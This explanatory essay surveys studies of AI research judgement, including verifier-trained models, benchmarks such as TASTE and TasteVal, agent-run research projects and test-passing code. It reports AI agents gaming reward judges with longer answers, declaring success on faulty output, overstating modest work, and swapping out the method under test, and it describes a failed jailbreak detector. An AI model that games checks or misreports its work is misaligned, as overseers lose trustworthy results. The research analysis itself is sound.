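The judging errors in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* came from real judges, so they were probably of mixed types. Plesner and colleagues did not sort them by type or run a dedicated test for reward hacking. They measured each judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but a model in training may produce new responses that its judge scores inaccurately. They also scored the trained models with the same kind of rubrics used in training, so they would not have detected a decline in a quality the rubrics left out.

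Their results show signs of such a problem. In the legal and financial training, average responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off before they finished, depending on the run. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar growth along with falling accuracy.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A cheap judge can help a model satisfy a rubric more often, at least for a time, but the model may still get worse in ways the rubric does not measure. For research judgement, this unmeasured decline is probably the more serious problem, because a better judge can apply the criteria more accurately but can't add considerations that experts failed to write down.

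### Does practice in maths and code carry over?

Reasoning learned on checkable problems might help with other tasks, so that models would not need a reward for each one, but the evidence is mixed. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports that such reasoning carried over poorly to everyday requests. It did help small Qwen3 models judge other models' answers, so habits such as checking may carry over when there is a definite error to find.

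Motwani and colleagues cite evidence that the performance gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as reinforcement learning has expanded. One would expect this if training helped mainly with the kinds of task it included. But the gap can also widen while performance on both improves, so it does not rule out that training on checkable tasks helps somewhat with open-ended ones.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests how well models judge critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Human experts have rated the critiques for quality. A model rates the same critiques, and its error depends on how well it ranks them. Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of 0.108 when it rated them immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first, so its skill at reasoning evidently gave it little help. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 more, reducing its error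 from 0.065 to 0.050. The test was small and did not isolate the effect of training on maths and code.

### Training a judge of conceptual reasoning

The researchers then trained Qwen directly on the experts' ratings. The model learned to output a digit from 0 to 9, and training rewarded it for putting probability near the expert's rating, since experts are uncertain too. This closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 on critiques the model had not seen. In one follow-up, training for longer on only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

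Most of the improvement came from rejecting poor critiques. Before training, the model scored 29% of the worst model-written critiques in one test set at least 0.9 out of 1, and after training it scored none of them that high. Part of this difference may be due to the researchers' use of other model judges to filter the critiques when building the dataset. The improvement persisted when they reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply memorised a style.

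This approach avoids an important weakness of rubrics because the experts do not have to explain their ratings. Ratings are also much easier to collect than complete examples of expert reasoning. But the approach teaches a model to agree with particular experts, and on a contested question other experts might give different ratings.

The researchers have not yet used the judge as a reward, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Worthless critiques often fooled the original model even without being optimised to do so. Training a model with the new judge as the reward would reinforce any critiques that still fool it.

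## How good is the research judgement of current models?

A test of research judgement has to compare a model's choices with a right answer, but the value of a research idea may not become clear for years. Tests from 2025 and 2026 therefore rely on substitutes, such as citations, expert opinion or the results of small experiments. Models do very well on some of these measures and little better than chance on others.

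Citations are the easiest substitute for a direct measure of research quality to collect. *TastyBench* (2025) began with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning. It kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for reasoning and ranked them by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Models compared the ideas in pairs, using summaries that left out the results. The leading models of late 2025 were poor at predicting the ranking.

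That may be weak evidence about their research judgement. Papers also attract citations because their authors are famous, their topic is fashionable or their code is easy to reuse. All 200 papers had at least 20 citations, so the sample excluded most work that nobody found useful, and a good judge should find that work easiest to reject.

### Predicting what experts prefer

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) treated the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answer in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, working alone for about six minutes. They then discussed it in pairs for about four minutes and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence for each question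 as weak, medium or strong.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time. The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so partners could not raise the agreement rate by persuading one another.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
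|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and selecting confident preferences before discussion raised it only to 59%. Combining the two raised it to 68%, though that figure comes from only 58 comparisons. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the partners' original scores, agreement was 57%, so the conversations probably added something that averaging did not.

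A model used recordings of the researchers' discussions to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct either problem in a minute. Other disagreements were harder to settle. The model attributed 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% to researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion.

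For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences from after the discussion, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. To estimate how well an expert would do, they took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. It did 77% of the time. The figure rises to 83% for the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

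The 77% is therefore a rough figure for agreement on fairly clear cases. It does not measure how often experts correctly predict which project would turn out better, because nobody carried out the projects. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences in the test, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's taste.

### How did models do on TASTE?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60% at maximum reasoning effort. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would score as high as Fable 5.

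Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer. Its score also rose with longer reasoning, from 46% to 58%, in the version of the test where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both versions.

Part of the shortfall seems to arise because models often favoured the proposal that answered its question more directly. The guidelines told both models and researchers to judge a proposal's quality, not how well it answered the question it was written for. On the 18 pairs written for a single question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. On the other 74 pairs it scored 69% with the questions visible, while the experts' estimated accuracy was 76%. Those 74 pairs are the part of the test most favourable to Fable 5, but they suggest that its gap with the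 experts may be smaller than the overall scores imply.

Models also judged importance poorly and relied on those judgements when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgements correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty matched the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own preferences. A model might have scored higher by picking the proposal it considered more novel.

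The comparison with experts is imperfect because the researchers could talk to a colleague and the models could not. Before discussion, researchers who felt confident and saw a gap of at least two points agreed with the other pair only 59% of the time on proposals for different questions. This is close to Fable 5's 60%, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the 59% measures agreement between two sets of hasty judgements, while the models had to predict the more reliable judgements that followed discussion.

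Baig and colleagues found that models do worse than researchers who have conferred. Their results do not show how models compare with a researcher working alone, and the study did not test whether models would improve by discussing the proposals with each other. A reasoning model may correct a misreading by reconsidering its answer without a partner, but it cannot learn about a paper it has never seen this way.

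### Judging arguments

Experts can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea for subjects such as philosophy and AI safety, where many questions have no accepted answer. Experts rate critiques of short texts from 0 to 1, and their ratings count as the right answer, as in the experiments that trained a Qwen model to judge critiques.

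One of the texts is an argument that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. Its example has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1.

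Cooper and colleagues considered this a typical failure, in which the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought. Yet extended thinking made little difference to the models they tested in 2025. Their best guess was that models had learned to think mainly from maths and code, and that the skill did not carry over.

The collection, called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an overall score, 60% of which comes from LMCA. Another 20% measures whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour, or where the model deals with near copies of itself.

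A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains. Because experts disagree to some extent, even an excellent judge would score only about 85. The other two parts have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. That result predates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Random guessing would score 0. Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, so those questions leave little room for improvement.

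Opus 5 was the best model on this index, but it scored only 51% on TASTE. One likely reason is that a bad critique often contains a mistake that a careful reader can point to, as in the Aunt Dahlia example, while a research proposal can be free of mistakes and still not be worth four months of work.

The index has weaknesses. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a high LMCA score mostly reflects agreement with one researcher. In the 2025 collection, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well partly by recognising the style of model-written text. A model's beliefs can also be perfectly consistent but wrong.

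### Running the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) assesses research judgement by measured results instead of expert opinion. It contains eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data and making models resist harmful requests. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the score. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and its final score comes from test data that it never sees.

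This division is meant to separate research judgement from programming skill. It does not seem to have held the models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it both planned the experiments and wrote the code.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding model and limits, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts spent 4–16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

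The main measure is how efficiently a model uses computing time:

1. Take the final score of whichever run did worse, the model's or the expert's.
2. Count the full 40 hours for that run.
3. Find how many hours the better run needed to reach the same score.
4. Divide the expert's hours by the model's.

If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another cancel out. This calculation doesn't count any progress a model makes after passing the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result to human terms.

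Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts. The size of its lead is very uncertain because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but scoring every model on the other seven hardly changed its result. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on those seven tasks, with an interval that includes 1. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

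The experts were paid by the hour, and their runs cost an average of $9,123 each, including computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 might have done even better with a larger budget. Claude Opus 5 seemed to use experiments more efficiently when the researchers made it keep thinking while the experiments ran, although the improvement was within the margin of error. It often wrote down a predicted result in advance and decided what would make it stop the experiment.

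Models still had some bad habits. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

Models and experts could do well without inventing anything new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed part of a known method. None introduced a component that was absent from the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

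### Choosing before seeing any results

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) tested whether models can tell in advance which experiments are worth running. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working once as a single researcher and once as a small team of copies. For each paper, they proposed five inexpensive experiments, set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the experiments from most to least worthwhile. Two other model instances then carried out the experiments, including the ones ranked last.

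Of 415 proposed experiments, 412 produced a result. Three models assessed whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was, and two models searched the literature for similar earlier work. By these standards, 194 of the 415 were sound, valuable and new. Many of these were fairly predictable next steps, and only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The models were much less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the model had written down first by only three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. Top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

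In 47% of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first. Models tended to start with obvious ideas and rank their proposals roughly in the order they had written them. On one paper, all eight runs by the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument.

Forecasting went somewhat better. Kanke measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a simple forecast based on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. However, a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five written plans, forecast about as well. The extra reading and searching that a model did while designing its experiments did not measurably improve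 its forecasts.

An accurate forecast is only part of good judgement, since a model can make an experiment easy to predict by setting an easy threshold. In four runs on one paper, models proposed testing the same idea, and all four results supported it. The three proposals with a threshold of five percentage points passed, but the fourth failed with a threshold of eight.

The main weakness of this test is that models supplied all the verdicts. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test, and all three judged the experiments after seeing the results. No human researchers attempted the same choices, and their first picks might have been no better than the models'. The models also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

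### Why do the results differ so much?

| Test | What the model does | What counts as right | Best or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TastyBench* | Chooses between summaries of published ideas | The paper that gathered citations faster | Poor for all the leading models tested |
| TASTE, by Baig and colleagues | Chooses between two proposals | A confident expert's preference after discussion | 60%, with experts at about 77% |
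| LMCA, by Cooper and colleagues | Rates critiques of a text | Experts' ratings | Part of an index with a best score of 73.6 and a ceiling of about 91 |
| TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | Plans a series of experiments on a set problem | Score on hidden test data | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts |
| rTaste, by Kanke | Proposes and ranks five experiments | Model auditors' verdicts after all have run | First choice not shown to beat the experiment written first |

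TasteVal and TASTE appear to conflict, even for the same model. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, about the same as guessing. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure, it had a multiplier of 1.12, roughly equal to the best expert attempts.

The tests measure different parts of research judgement. In TasteVal, someone has already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. A Researcher with a bad idea loses some computing time, sees the score and tries something else. These are close to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein expect people to develop reliable intuitions. In TASTE and rTaste, the model must decide what is worth doing before any result exists. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made their tasks easy to check and did not measure skill in choosing problems.

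They also tested a version of four tasks without the quick score. The Researcher knew that a final score existed but not how it was calculated, and it could not see any scores along the way. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. But both multipliers fell, as one would expect if quick feedback accounts for part of the models' success.

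Without the score, the models could still run experiments, and in almost every run they built their own tests to measure progress. Opus 5 usually found public data similar to what it guessed the final test would contain. A person choosing between two four-month projects can't run comparable tests in an afternoon.

A model that sees something the experts have missed gains points on TasteVal, because its experiments work, but loses points on TASTE, where the experts' preference is the right answer by definition. TASTE could therefore underestimate a model with better judgement than the experts, although nothing in its results suggests that current models are failing for this reason.

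### What weak judgement costs

A model can write many research ideas cheaply, so a weak judge may seem good enough if it has plenty to choose from. A simple calculation shows how far this works. Suppose that the true quality of ideas and a judge's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An idea whose score is s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of r × s. If the judge picks the idea with the highest score, the expected gain over a random pick is

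r × (the average highest value among n draws from a normal distribution).

The highest of 16 scores is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' actual quality, picking the top-scored idea of 16 gains 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations. This is slightly less than the 0.56 that a perfect judge gains by picking the better of two ideas.

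| Ideas to choose from | Gain with correlation 0.3 | Gain with correlation 0.6 | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |

An idea 0.53 standard deviations above average is better than about 70% of ideas, while one at 1.77 is better than about 96%. Going from 16 ideas to 100 adds only 0.22 standard deviations for the weak judge, whereas doubling its correlation to 0.6 adds 0.53 without any new ideas. Taking the weak judge's scores at face value also badly overestimates its choice, since its top-scored idea of 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above average but has an expected quality only 0.53 above.

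A correlation of r = 0.3 is a reasonable illustration for current models. Under the same assumptions, a judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 60% when r is 0.3. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, but on pairs chosen because an expert saw a clear difference, so it would probably do worse on ordinary pairs. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, which can differ from true quality.

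People face the same problem. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 40 research proposals, selected the two they liked best, and entered them anonymously in a real selection meeting for a research programme. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are weak evidence, but neither was an obvious winner, even though they had been carefully chosen from 40.

Combining several judges' scores helps if the judges make different mistakes. By the formula for combining cues, if four judges each have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and their errors are independent, their combined score has a correlation of about 0.53. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the combined figure is only 0.36. Models may well share many errors. In rTaste, a model's rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of models from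 other companies.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for exceptional ideas. If a few projects are worth far more than all the others, the average correlation is a poor measure of a judge, who mainly needs to recognise those few. Kanke's results are discouraging here. When models ranked experiments they had been shown, their top choice was less likely than a random pick to be one that was not obvious and went beyond the original paper.

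Where experiments are cheap, a team can avoid most of this loss by running them. In rTaste, a single researcher's five experiments cost about $15 in total, including proposing them. Pilot studies can also improve the choice among more expensive projects. If pilot results correlate at 0.6 with the value of the full projects, piloting all 16 ideas doubles the gain from 0.53 to 1.06 standard deviations.

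## What happens when agents carry out whole research projects?

After choosing an idea, a researcher still has to plan the experiments, get the code to work, notice when a result makes no sense and decide what the evidence supports. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models do nearly all of this for papers on machine learning. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

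### Four attempts at a paper

The system had six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One combined two published papers into a new idea. The others proposed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the results, decided what to do after a failure and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write and run the programs and draft the text. Trehan and Chopra kept the tools simple to see how far models could get with little help.

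| Project | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a card game | Failed at the coding stage |
| Planning | Join a planner to a learned model of an unpredictable environment | The experiment could not test the hypothesis |
| World model | Train a model of an environment to preserve what images mean instead of every pixel | The standard method used for comparison did not work |
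| Jailbreak detection | Spot attempts to get round a model's safety training by checking whether its answers vary | The conference accepted a paper showing that the method fails |

### Mistakes that better execution would prevent

The coding model kept returning to tools that were probably common in its training text. For the Hanabi project, it installed unmaintained game software. It had instructions to use an alternative, but it misattributed an unrelated error to the new software and switched back. Up-to-date documentation at the coding stage reduced such mistakes but did not end them.

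The models also lost track of earlier work. The coding agent made up settings for experiments instead of looking them up in the plan, and it misremembered functions it had written itself. When drafting the paper, it consulted only recent files, so the draft read like a list of experiments without explaining why they were done. A shared settings file and a log of each session helped. Newer training data and a better memory should prevent many mistakes of both kinds.

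A third problem, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, was partly a failure of execution and partly one of judgement. In the planning project, the program was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required training steps in an hour. Claude Code responded by replacing the planner, which the project was meant to test, with a simpler standard method. Faster code would have removed the reason for the change, but the agent also failed to recognise that the change defeated the purpose of the experiment.

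### Mistakes of judgement

The planning project had a worse design flaw. The agents tested their method on FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both their method and the one they compared it with almost never fell in, so the experiment could not show which was better. The agents also used only one random seed, so they could not tell how much the results varied by chance. Trehan and Chopra class this as a lack of scientific taste.

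The agents on the world-model project lacked specialist knowledge. Their baseline, the existing method that the new one had to beat, was Dreamer, which learns by acting in an environment and observing the results. The agents planned to train it on a fixed set of recordings instead, and their code replaced the real rewards with zeros. The resulting baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents went ahead with the comparison, even though beating a broken baseline would have shown nothing about the new method.

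Finally, agents declared success too early. They reported that experiments had worked when the output was plainly faulty, and in drafts they described modest work as "the first ever paper" in its area. One cause was that the evaluation agent read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw results. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too optimistic.

Models could recognise some of these mistakes afterwards. The evaluation agent noticed that FrozenLake was too easy and that the Dreamer baseline was broken. In both cases it had something definite to compare, such as two nearly identical scores or a published benchmark. A rule that halted any project with a baseline far below the published figure would have stopped the world-model comparison, but it would not have helped the agents choose a more informative test than FrozenLake.

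### How the successful project worked

The accepted paper began with the idea that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, might make the model waver between refusing and complying. The proposed detector collects several answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and computes their entropy:

−Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers refuse, one complies and one hedges, the entropy is about 0.95. If all five refuse, it is zero.

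The detector missed 85–98% of jailbreak prompts, mainly because well-trained models tend to refuse in the same standard words every time. This makes the entropy low, so the detector treats the prompt as safe. After the first experiment failed, the revision agent, which was a model, made a good research decision by proposing to study why the method did not work instead of trying to show that it did.

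People still contributed a good deal of judgement. Trehan and Chopra picked this project because it looked the easiest to complete, putting feasibility ahead of novelty. They spotted faulty outputs and weak statistics that the agents had missed, and they had the draft's claims toned down. Three of the four reviewers, including the only human, rated the paper a borderline accept.

Four projects are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra observed the failures but did not count them. The models also date from 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 has since used experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts on the set problems in TasteVal, so current models would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

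### Turning an idea into a plan

Several of the failures began in the plan. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested planning separately in *Idea2Plan*. They took 200 leading papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, all released after the models' training data ended, and had a model extract the idea from each abstract. The tested models wrote a research plan from each idea alone, and a model judge graded the plan using yes-or-no questions based on the full paper.

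The research question in one paper was whether a jailbroken model's answers are any good. GPT-5's plan earned credit for proposing to measure accuracy among answers that were not refusals, but lost credit for omitting a check of whether performance fell more on harder tasks. Overall, GPT-5 met about 62% of the criteria with a one-line prompt.

A later test used 100 papers from 2026 and a newer model, GPT-5.5. The model was tested both alone and inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a tool for finding and reading papers. The last column gives the score of a plan based on the original paper.

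| Part of the plan | GPT-5.5 alone | With Codex and paper search | Plan based on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 84.9% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| Key literature | 17.5% | 40.5% | 89.4% |
| Methods | 81.5% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| Experiments | 67.3% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Resources and ethics | 59.0% | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Overall | 62.0% | 75.1% | 85.8% |

GPT-5.5 scored 62.0% on its own, but this can't be compared directly with GPT-5's score because the two tests used different papers. With Codex, GPT-5.5 came close to the reference plans on methods, and its main weakness was finding the right earlier work. Search tools can be unreliable for this. In the 2025 test, an agent searched for a 2015 paper by title and authors, but the search engine returned only papers from 2016 onwards.

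These scores measure how much of a published project's plan a model can reconstruct, so a different plan might lose points even if it is just as good. A plan can also contain every expected element and still fail because two of them don't fit together, as with Dreamer and the fixed recordings.

When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans extracted from published papers, the score for its plans fell from 40.8% to 31.6%. Most of the drop was in the part on resources and ethics, because papers often leave out practical details such as how much computing time a project took, and the model learned to leave them out too.

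### Do the ideas work when people carry them out?

In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel and exciting than those from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether that advantage lasted once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random, without saying where it came from. Nineteen ideas were by human experts and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whose ideas they were.

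| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but it doesn't establish that its ideas were worse.

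Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed it would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's ideas had seemed exciting because they included studies with native speakers or other experts, but the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Six ideas changed in this way, but excluding them did not alter the conclusions. Reviewers also rated both groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution is an unlikely explanation.

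Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the results may not apply to current models or to other fields. The study also shows that experts can easily misjudge an untested idea. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly related, and among the model's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting afterward.

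If running an idea reveals its faults, one remedy is to run many ideas and let the model learn from the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on two problems in training language models, using an automated system to write the code and run the experiments. Models that used earlier results to search for better ideas often found meaningful ones, but their progress tended to level off early. Reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

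That outcome makes sense if training rewards average success. Suppose a safe idea has a 90% chance of a gain of 1, and a bold one has a 5% chance of a gain of 10. The average gain is 0.9 for the safe idea and 0.5 for the bold one, so training favours the safe one. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments and keep only the best result should try bold ideas, since at least one would almost certainly succeed.

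### Do working programs satisfy the people who need them?

Code can pass automatic tests and still not be ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to use.

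All four passing submissions had too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. One passed even though it did not correctly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average. The model had therefore done much of the work, but from the test score alone the work would have looked finished.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. To measure how much their decisions varied, METR also had them review 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%.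 After METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests would have been acceptable.

Many of the rejections were for poor style or failure to follow a project's conventions, which can be partly tacit, but some were for changes that did not solve the problem or broke other code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from a pull request may check for one specific solution instead of any correct one. That seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the tests rejected acceptable work on only one of the 27 problems that maintainers rechecked.

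METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

Results on more varied paid work also suggest that models can improve quickly without an exact test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score 13 months earlier. However, a freelance project is easier to judge than a research programme, because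 someone has already decided what to make and the result can be compared with a professional's version.

### Proving theorems that nobody knew how to prove

If models could succeed only where someone knew the steps, they would probably have made little progress on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the formula's error. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

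On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which both he and Claude contributed ideas. Alpöge started in an easier setting, then steered the search towards one where two ideas had a chance of combining. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. As recently as 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted by Trehan and Chopra, thought language models were not yet likely to supply the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

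The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm within a day that all the steps were valid. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts must also check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. This takes far less work than reading the proof, because they need to examine only the statement and the definitions it uses. The organisations that develop Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the result the day after the announcement.

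Nobody had a procedure for finding this proof, but a reliable check can make up for that. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of finding a valid argument for a difficult step. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean will reject all the failures. Now suppose the only check is a judge who wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. Because successes are so rare, the judge will approve about 50 bad arguments and five good ones, so only about 9% of the approved arguments will be right.

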